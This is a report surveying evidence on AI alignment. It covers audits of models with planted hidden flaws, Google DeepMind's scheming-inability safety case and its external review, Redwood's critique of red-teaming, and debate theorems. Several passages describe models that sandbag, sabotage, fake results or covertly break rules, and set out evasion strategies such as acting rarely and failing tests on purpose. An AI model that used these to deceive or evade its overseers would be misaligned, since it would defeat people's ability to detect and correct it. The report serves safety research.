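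AI models can now do much of this work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a model that wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for part of a compiler, with a human guiding it and an existing proof as a template. Experts had spent several months writing the template's roughly 4,200 lines. A proof checker verifies the result, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

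Estimates of what AI proof would cost vary widely. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) multiplies seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate proof goals by the $12.60 that one AI prover spent per benchmark problem, for a total of $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees. Another tool, in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026), cost about $0.50 to $1.20 per goal on average, including preparation. At that rate, 70,000 goals would cost less than $100,000, though seL4's goals may well be harder. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (October 2026) reports a prover that solved every problem in two of five benchmarks and cost up to 31% less than its strongest competitor. Even the highest of these estimates is probably below the cost of 20 person-years of expert work, but none includes the cost of deciding what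 to prove.

Making proofs easier to produce does little to improve p_B for a device that engineers would have verified anyway, because most of the doubt about such a device concerns its specification and its connections to the outside world. It does let engineers now consider larger programs for the simple channel's role. But a larger program has a longer specification and more connections, and Fonseca and colleagues found nearly all of their bugs in those parts.

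Easier verification could also provide the statistics that have always been missing for p_B. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, it would take 98 similar verified systems with no critical failure to support an estimate of 1 in 100, and nearly 10,000 to support 1 in 10,000. AI models might be able to verify that many systems, which human experts could never have done. Someone would have to follow the systems in service for years and record every failure. If the same model had helped to write all the specifications, they might share its misunderstandings, and the 98 systems would then provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

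## Audits of models with deliberately planted flaws

Researchers who audit AI models for hidden aims can make their own positive controls, so they don't have to wait years for failure statistics. They train a model to have a hidden flaw and give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. They call the model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists experiment on, and the exercise an auditing game.

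### Three of four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The planted flaw was a tendency to exploit reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. If a reward model has an odd bias, a chatbot can earn high scores by catering to it instead of being helpful. Marks and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

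Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public copy of the auditing game model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The copy also exploited five biases that its training text described but that it had not been trained to exploit, so the training seems to have given it a general aim and not just a set of specific habits.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that investigated the original model found its hidden aim. That is a detection rate of 75%, but with only four teams the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 99%. All four teams examined the same flawed model, so the exercise couldn't measure how often they would have reported a hidden aim in a model that had none.

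*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model about its aims never worked under realistic conditions. Less direct methods sometimes did. When Marks and colleagues had a model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about its biases. When it continued a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that AI agents playing the same auditing game relied mainly on searching the training data and on interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read. Outside auditors of a commercial model usually have access to neither the training data nor these tools.

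### Automated auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can run it often enough to measure a success rate. Anthropic's agent solved the Marks game in 13% of its runs, and in 42% when another program combined the findings of many parallel runs. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used the game to develop it. A different agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberately poor research and code that fakes its test results.

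*AuditBench* is a much larger set, with 56 flawed versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, made by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, acted as the auditor and investigated every flawed model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the flawed model, and the table shows how its success rate changed when it also had one other tool.

| Tool besides ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
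|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper writes raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Helper writes the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that generates many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. Steering towards honesty hurt the audits because it often made models produce false reports of flaws, and the auditor wasted time following them up.

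The way a flaw was planted affected the auditor's success rate about as much as the choice of tool. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. Averaged over all tools, the auditor found 51.3% of these behaviours. It found only 22.2% when the models had learned from examples and received the stronger training. On those models, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

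Some behaviours were also far easier to find than others. With chat alone, the auditor identified an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's reports, it identified them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. An overall detection rate therefore depends heavily on which flaws the researchers planted.

Flaws that appear only in rare circumstances are even harder to find. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. They tried five methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, with 30 attempts for each. When the auditor didn't know the politician's name, no method exposed the flaw, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered it. The methods also found nothing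 in the unaltered models, so without the name, a clean result was equally likely whether or not a model had the flaw (a likelihood ratio of 1). When the auditor knew the name, direct questions exposed the flaw in up to 17% of answers.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test of a model's behaviour can find certain planted flaws, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

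### The missing false-alarm rate

If an auditor detects flaws 58% of the time, as the best configuration in *AuditBench* does, a flawed model passes the audit 42% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean audit is 0.42 divided by the chance that a sound model passes (1 minus the false-alarm rate). The last column below assumes a 50% prior chance that the model is flawed.

| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean audit | Chance that the model is flawed |
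|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 | 30% |
| 20% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 40% | 0.70 | 41% |
| 58% | 1.00 | 50% |

Nobody can say which row applies, because the main experiments in *AuditBench* audited only flawed models. The scoring also makes this hard to work out afterwards, because the auditor always finishes with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. It never declares a model clean, and given a sound model it would presumably produce ten wrong guesses. In a real audit, someone would have to check the guesses and throw out the false ones, and would probably throw out some correct ones too. The 58% is therefore probably too high for that auditor, although an auditor using a stronger model might do better. For the hardest group of models, with a detection rate of 22.2%, a clean audit would lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 44%, even if the auditor never raised a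 false alarm.

False alarms can be very common. Lamerton and Roger also ran audits in which Petri was given both the politician and the trigger. It drew loyal-looking behaviour from their smallest flawed model in 40% of 20 audits, and from the unaltered original in 70%.

A few blind exercises have included sound models. The UK AI Security Institute ran one on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of them sandbaggers and three sound. The team that built them gave two of the sound models strange habits, such as piling up double negatives, to provoke false alarms. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had identified one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three sound models. They missed the other sandbagger and wrote that they were confident that it was the only model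 that should be deployed.

The auditors then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one sound model, but they lost confidence in their earlier correct accusation, so they ended with two right answers out of five. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on the relevant test for one of them. It sometimes improved sound models too, so it works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues say their numbers are too small to estimate detection rates.

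Anthropic had a much better result in January 2026, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had not been trained to do so. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's summaries and scores were enough to identify only one saboteur. The researcher caught the other two by reading the transcripts that the auditor had rated most worrying.

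The game was small, and fairly easy because these saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. Taken separately, catching three out of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms in two cases is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

The best measurements of how often auditors catch sabotage and how often they make false accusations come from audits of research records, not of models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert played a dishonest AI researcher, completing ten projects honestly and then producing 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, working for up to 90 minutes on each with help from AI. When suspicion of 54% or more counted as an accusation, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged records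 and accused 31% of the honest ones. A sabotaged record was therefore 0.49/0.69, or 0.71, times as likely as an honest one to pass, so a clean audit lowers a 50% chance of sabotage to 42%. With a threshold of 30%, they caught 82% but accused 73%, and a clean audit lowers the chance to 40%. Overall, the auditors did not perform significantly better than guessing.

More auditors would help only up to a point. Shenoy and colleagues scored each audit by how many of the saboteur's 33 tricks it identified, with half credit for a partial answer. One auditor scored 21.9% on average, and the best answers of two auditors combined scored 33.9%. They would have reached about 39% if they had missed tricks independently. For 16 of the 33 tricks, no auditor gave even a partly correct answer. The best AI auditors seem somewhat better than people at telling sabotaged records from honest ones. Given one of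 each, Claude Fable 5.1 would rate the sabotaged record as more suspicious 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the human auditors, though the sample is too small to be sure of the difference.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

These detection rates are relevant to a real audit only if flaws that arise in ordinary training are about as hard to find as planted ones. There are good reasons to think that many planted flaws are easier to find. Researchers usually plant them with a short burst of training on a single behaviour, which can leave obvious traces in the model's internal activity. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* argues that the way researchers select these models also makes their flaws easier to find than natural ones. Researchers build flawed models because they can't find natural misalignment by testing behaviour, but the models they build are ones in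 which such tests do find misalignment.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects how easily a planted flaw can be detected. They planted three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, in 61 small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks still varied widely in how easy they were to detect with interpretability tools. One tool, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity, led to the right quirk in 41.1% of tests on average. It did so in only 10.8% of tests when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's normal training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. The figure was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk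 by imitating another flawed model.

The Marks game shows the same sensitivity. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same aim in a different base model, using somewhat different training. The two indirect methods that had sometimes worked on the original model almost never worked on the new one.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models never had to write out reasoning about it that an auditor might have read. The models in *AuditBench* were also trained not to confess their flaws, which may not be true of models whose flaws arise by accident.

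Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many published flawed models had lost some general ability. They then planted biases about patients' race, sex and age in a model that answers medical questions, and examined how much an interpretability tool revealed about each bias. The tool revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the bias about sex in models that had kept more of their conversational quality. Clumsy training that makes a model unrealistic can therefore make an audit look either better or worse than it is, so the published rates can't be corrected by simply lowering them all.

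The best evidence that results can carry over comes from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). Its method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small random share of the parameters change, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the hidden behaviour learns it faster than one that doesn't. The method distinguished five flawed models from matched sound ones, which ten prompting attacks couldn't do. It also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the model they were made from.

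Kane and colleagues then tried the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Qwen3.6, an open model, tends to claim that it has run code when it hasn't. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When training could change only 5% of the parameters, Qwen's false claims about code reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced, compared with 0% for anger and drug recommendations. The method also distinguished Gemma 3, which expresses distress in long conversations, from two models that don't.

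This is encouraging, but the auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour before testing for it, and other researchers had already discovered both of these behaviours. Natural flaws that were easy enough to find may be no more representative than planted ones. Anthropic's agents also found unplanted behaviours in Claude 4. This shows that such tools can find natural flaws, but it doesn't show what share they miss. Researchers could estimate that share, at least for flaws that eventually surface, by giving blinded auditors older models whose problems became known only after release.

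## Google DeepMind's safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to scheme

A developer who can't rule out that a model has hidden aims can instead argue that the model isn't capable of acting on them. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Their main evidence is that the model failed most of a set of tests. Few developers have published an alignment argument this explicit, and in April 2026 a group of outsiders published a detailed attempt to refute it.

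### Two abilities that a schemer needs

The argument considers three ways a model working inside an AI company could do severe harm: sabotaging the company's code, sabotaging its research, or steering its decisions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the claim that all three require at least basic situational awareness (a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment) and stealth (the ability to get around oversight) at the level of the most skilled humans.

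Phuong and colleagues justify the high bar for stealth by comparing the model to an employee. They argue that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would have to match those people's skill. A model that lacks either ability can't do severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. The developer therefore doesn't have to determine those goals, which auditors find very hard to do.

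Eleven tests measure situational awareness. In most of them, the model can finish a task only if it notices that its own setup is blocking it and changes that setup. Five more measure stealth by giving the model an objective to achieve without arousing an overseer's suspicion. The researchers want the model to succeed in both sets, so the tests measure what it can do rather than what it would choose to do.

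Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 attempts at each test. It never succeeded on eight of the awareness tests, though by the rule of three it might still succeed up to 6% of the time on each. It seldom succeeded on three of the stealth tests, but on the other two it succeeded in about 44% and 35% of attempts, similar to human performance. The table shows how many tests Google DeepMind counted as solved by this model and two later ones.

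| Model | Situational awareness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 11 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that the number of stealth tests fell because the team dropped one that earlier models could already solve. The team assumed that Deep Think would solve it too. If Gemini 3 Pro would also solve it, all three models have the same stealth score.

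### Four person-months of review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months together. Some had never worked on a safety case before. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

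The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of its members, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with John Rushby. Rushby also worked on the two-channel argument for reactors. The method separates a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A case is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. The reviewers read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another. Two of them then went through every step looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The team also wrote "counter-cases", which argue that the case hasn't established its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because a developer is inclined to believe its own argument.

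The reviewers found that Phuong and colleagues do not define important terms such as severe harm, top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. Another Google DeepMind paper describes severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves society to set the threshold. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

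The case also covers only "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Search. It is unclear whether "the model" includes the tools, memory and other software it would be used with. The main claim in the paper's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", covers far more than scheming. It is also stronger than the abstract's claim that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of such harm.

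A developer can publish a safety case with several undefined terms, whereas a proof checker would reject a theorem that had any. The reviewers did apply a strict standard, though, judging the case as support for a release even though they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on one or meant it as research. They also describe its gaps as typical of the field and praise the company for publishing the argument at all.

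### Does severe harm require stealth?

The high bar for stealth depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for this claim, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph with the comparison to employees.

They offer two main counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the usual controls without stealth and reached a system with a lot of power.

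Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents. They show that oversight can miss a disastrous change, but not how often it would miss a deliberate one. A saboteur can pick the most damaging change, but may be caught after a few failed attempts. Still, CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample to the claim that people "cannot" cause severe harm, and one is enough to refute it. People may well cause such harm only rarely, but a model running in thousands of copies has far more opportunities than any employee.

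Phuong and colleagues themselves list several ways the comparison with employees could fail. A model may act too fast for people to follow, write more code than they can review, or be overseen less closely because close oversight is expensive. The reviewers add that in one of the stealth tests, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. A model also needs little stealth where nobody is checking. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes how Gemini 3 covertly broke an explicit rule in an official tutorial and the violation went unnoticed.

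Situational awareness may also be less necessary than assumed in the safety case, because the instructions, documents and stored notes that a company gives a model can contain much of what it would otherwise have to work out. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one.

### How much the failed tests show

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence by likelihood ratios used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, rather than numbers. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlap, and most of the disagreement is about whether the tests measure the right thing, which calculation can't settle. The reviewers still recommend the exercise to others if time permits.

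They concluded that the tests moderately confirm that the model can't reliably do what the tests ask. They only weakly confirm the claim that matters, that the model lacks the stealth and awareness it would need for severe harm in real use. (The reviewers don't claim that it has these abilities.)

The evidence is less varied than it appears, because nine of the eleven awareness tests are versions of the same problem. The reviewers count about three distinct tests. If a model with basic situational awareness had an even chance of failing each kind of test, it would fail eleven independent tests once in 2,048 tries, but three tests once in eight. The reviewers think only two of the five stealth tests give meaningful support to the claim that the model is unable to scheme. Two others, on which the model did about as well as people, count slightly against it.

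A model may also fail a test because it lacks a skill the test wasn't meant to measure. If it fails a stealth test because it plans badly, it probably can't scheme effectively today. But the test hasn't measured its stealth, and better planning software could make up for the bad planning without any change to the model. The tests also mostly examined the model by itself in single sessions, whereas a model in use may have more tools and a memory that lasts across sessions.

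### Why inability arguments expire

An argument that a model is too weak to do harm stops working when models get stronger. Phuong and colleagues expected their argument to hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within about four months. The reviewers object that this limit isn't tied to anything measurable. They want a safety case to state which results or changes would make it invalid.

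The developer's own work also weakens this argument, because customers want models that understand their surroundings, plan ahead and anticipate what people will think, and those skills make a model better at scheming. Companies also update models between tests. Google DeepMind ran the stealth and awareness tests for Gemini 3 Pro on a similar earlier version, and relied on more general tests to conclude that the final version was not materially more capable.

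Google DeepMind tests often and sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if a model scores below them, a dangerous model is unlikely to follow before the next round of tests. This is reasonable if abilities grow fairly steadily, but it gives little protection against a sudden jump.

### Models that recognise a test

The other weakness of inability arguments is that a model may do badly on purpose. This is particularly awkward here because a model needs situational awareness to recognise that it is being tested, and one with enough of it might hide it by failing. A low score would then be about as likely from a very capable schemer as from a model that can't scheme. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but the reviewers found that the team had taken no measures against it.

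It also undermines the protection that comes from needing two abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has enough awareness despite its scores, and the same chance that it has enough stealth. If these are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. A 5% chance that it has both and deliberately failed both sets of tests would raise the total to about 6%, so most of the risk would come from a common cause, as it can with the reactor's two channels.

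Gradual progress is again the best defence against deliberate failure. A model has to be fairly capable to recognise a test and fail it convincingly, so if the developer tests every new model, an earlier one that was worse at hiding its ability should have started to pass. The scores so far don't show this, but they are hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, yet did no better on most of the stealth tests and much worse on one. Deliberate failure seems a less likely explanation than chance or an ordinary change in behaviour, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

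Recognising a test doesn't always make a model hold back. According to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, recognising a test made Gemini models behave more safely in some cases and less safely in others, where they decided the test measured their ability to deceive and that they ought to pass it. In an inability test, the second reaction is harmless because it makes the model seem more dangerous than it otherwise would.

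Developers can also check directly for deliberate failure. One way is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the answer, though a transcript can meet both standards and still leave something out. Another way is to train the model to do well on the test. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, this restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Such training before a stealth test would make a low score considerably more convincing, if the result carries over to models that underperform for reasons of their own.

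### Google DeepMind's policy in 2026

Google DeepMind still argues from its models' inability to scheme, and now does so more formally. In September 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework* described the capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and did not tie them to decisions about acceptable risk. Two months later, Google DeepMind nevertheless relied on the inability argument in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but Google DeepMind concluded that severe harm was still very unlikely because the model lacked stealth and situational awareness.

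The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, defines a "tracked capability level" at which a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, the company accepts the risk because the model should lack the abilities needed to do serious damage, which is an inability argument. The framework does not state whether any particular Gemini model has reached the tracked capability level.

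Once a model reaches the level, the company can no longer rely on inability alone. It then periodically assesses the remaining risk, considering the model's tendencies and the defences against it. It may accept the risk if the defences are adequate or if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. The framework requires a full safety case only at higher levels, such as when models substantially speed up AI research. So the 2025 argument could fail for a model without the company having to replace it with a new safety case.

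### Can red-teaming show that a model isn't scheming?

When models become too capable for a developer to argue that they can't scheme, the developer might look for evidence that they aren't inclined to. The obvious method is to test a model in many situations that would tempt a schemer and see what it does. The safety organisation Redwood Research argues against relying on this method in *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming*.

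Redwood starts with a 20% chance that a model is a schemer. It wants a procedure that blocks 95% of schemers and only 10% of other models, which would leave a 1% chance of releasing a schemer. A model that isn't a schemer would then be 18 times as likely to pass as one that is. Redwood rounds this factor to 20, and guesses that red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2. That would lower the chance that a model that passes is a schemer only to about 11%. Even a test that correctly identifies 90% of schemers and 90% of other models, a factor of 9, would leave a 2.7% chance.

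The main reason for the low guess is that a schemer has simple ways to stay harmless in tests. It could wait for a situation too detailed for testers to have faked, or it could act only very rarely. Suppose testers can run one test for every 1,000 times people will use the model, and the model misbehaves at random, on average three times over its whole deployment. It then has a 95% chance of misbehaving at least once in use, but only a 0.3% chance of doing so in the tests. A clean test result would therefore be almost no evidence that the model is safe, even though the model never had to recognise a test.

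Searching harder doesn't necessarily help, because a strong enough search can make almost any model behave badly. Testers must then decide whether the model was scheming or the search merely confused it. Redwood also expects developers to train models on inputs much like the tests, which could teach a scheming model to recognise the tests. And because so much depends on judgement, a developer under pressure could interpret the results in its own favour.

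Parts of this argument have good replies, some of which Redwood makes itself. The first schemers may be careless, in which case red-teaming could expose them clearly. Acting rarely is a bad strategy if a model gets only a few chances to cause a catastrophe. Either strategy also requires the model to reason its way to the same plan every time, although Redwood thinks powerful models will probably manage this.

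The required factor also depends on the starting odds. Someone who thinks there is only a 2% chance that a model is scheming would get down to 1% with a factor of 2. The factor of 2 is a guess, whereas auditors can measure detection rates on models with planted flaws. Redwood answers that developers would have to be very confident that real schemers behave like planted ones, and the auditing experiments give little reason for such confidence. Five tests with a factor of 2 each would give a combined factor of 32 only if they were independent, and a schemer that fools one test by waiting would probably fool them all.

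Redwood thinks these doubts apply less to inability arguments, and also less to control arguments, which hold that the safeguards around a model would stop it even if it were scheming. This seems right while models are weak. An inability test measures the model's best effort, which the developer can use training to elicit, but nobody knows how to train a schemer to reveal its intentions. This advantage shrinks as models get better at failing on purpose, and it disappears once they are capable of scheming.

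### Criticism from safety engineering

Safety cases are appealing partly because they have worked in other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the name but left out much of the method. They write that the record of those industries is no reason to trust AI safety cases if AI developers don't use the techniques that made safety cases work for reactors and aircraft.

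Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that most published work on AI safety cases considers only whether to release a finished model. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, which testing confirms, whereas the evidence in an AI safety case tends to be that testers couldn't make the model do anything bad. Feakins and colleagues warn that such a case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision someone has already made.

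They also found AI safety cases that cite evidence for a claim without arguing why the evidence supports it. The April 2026 reviewers found the same fault in Google DeepMind's case, which does not separately argue that the stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real sabotage. They also concluded that other safety-critical industries never accept tests of a product as sufficient without evidence about the organisation and process that produced the product.

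The criticism is fair, but acting on it would help less with scheming than with engines, where engineers know which design decisions keep an engine from breaking up. Nobody knows which training decisions keep a model from scheming, so even a full record of how a company trained its model would not settle whether the model would scheme.

Developers can already explain why some training decisions matter. Google DeepMind reports that, apart from minor exceptions and a penalty for length, it did not reward Gemini 3 Pro for the content of its written reasoning. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it goes on to do. Avoiding those rewards gives people more reason to believe the transcripts, including when they check whether the model failed a test on purpose.

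## A safety case for alignment built on a theorem about debate

In a training method called debate, two copies of a model argue over the answer to a question, a weaker judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. Researchers have theorems about the kind of model this method should produce. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might one day use such a theorem to argue that a highly capable model is safe. Its argument is closer in form to a cryptographic reduction than any other published argument about alignment, because it derives safety from a theorem and a list of assumptions.

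### Narrowing a large claim to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for questions that people can't judge directly. Its central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, models that learn to win debates should learn to be honest.

Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are seven primes between 1 and 16. There are six, and the other debater, Bob, disputes the claim. Alice must then say how many are in each half of the range, and she answers four for 1 to 8 and three for 9 to 16. Bob points to the upper half, which has only two. Alice splits that half into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob points to the second group. Alice now claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. Bob picks the last pair, Alice must name the prime and says 15, and the judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5.

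The judge has only added small numbers and tested one of them. With a range of a billion numbers, Alice would have to split about 30 times, and the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If both debaters play optimally, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any problem that a computer could solve in a modest amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take exponentially long. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob needs that power because he has to count the primes in a large range to find the false half.

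Without it, a liar can win with an obfuscated argument, one that contains a flaw nobody can find. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows from a fast test that the number is not prime, so at least one of her statements must be false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one. The same problem came up in experiments with human debaters.

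### Theorems for debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In their protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computation. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however long the task is. They also formalised one of their main theorems in Lean. However, the debaters must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check step by step. For a large change to a program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

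*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now only states how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to his error.

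Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way one level down, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw from everyone.

The theorem states that at the equilibrium of this game, where neither player could do noticeably better by changing strategy, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if two conditions hold. The model must be able to correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ. For example,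 if two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects the answer, which makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe.

The conditions are stricter than they sound, because each may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the depth of the debate. Both players must also be within the same amount of their best possible payoff. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees 95% correct answers, but ε/ρ^(d+1) is only about 1 in 400,000. The computation that the proof allows Bob, relative to Alice, grows with the square of the inverse of this fraction, so cryptographers would call the result loose.

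The main theorem was false as stated in the original June 2025 preprint because of how the preprint defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error. The safety case sketch came out a month before the preprint and cited the protocol as forthcoming.

### From the theorem to a working system

The sketch is about a somewhat superhuman model that does AI research inside an AI company. The model works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and hands over a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. Most of the AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues criticise rely on tests of a finished model, whereas the central evidence in this one comes from how the developer trains the model.

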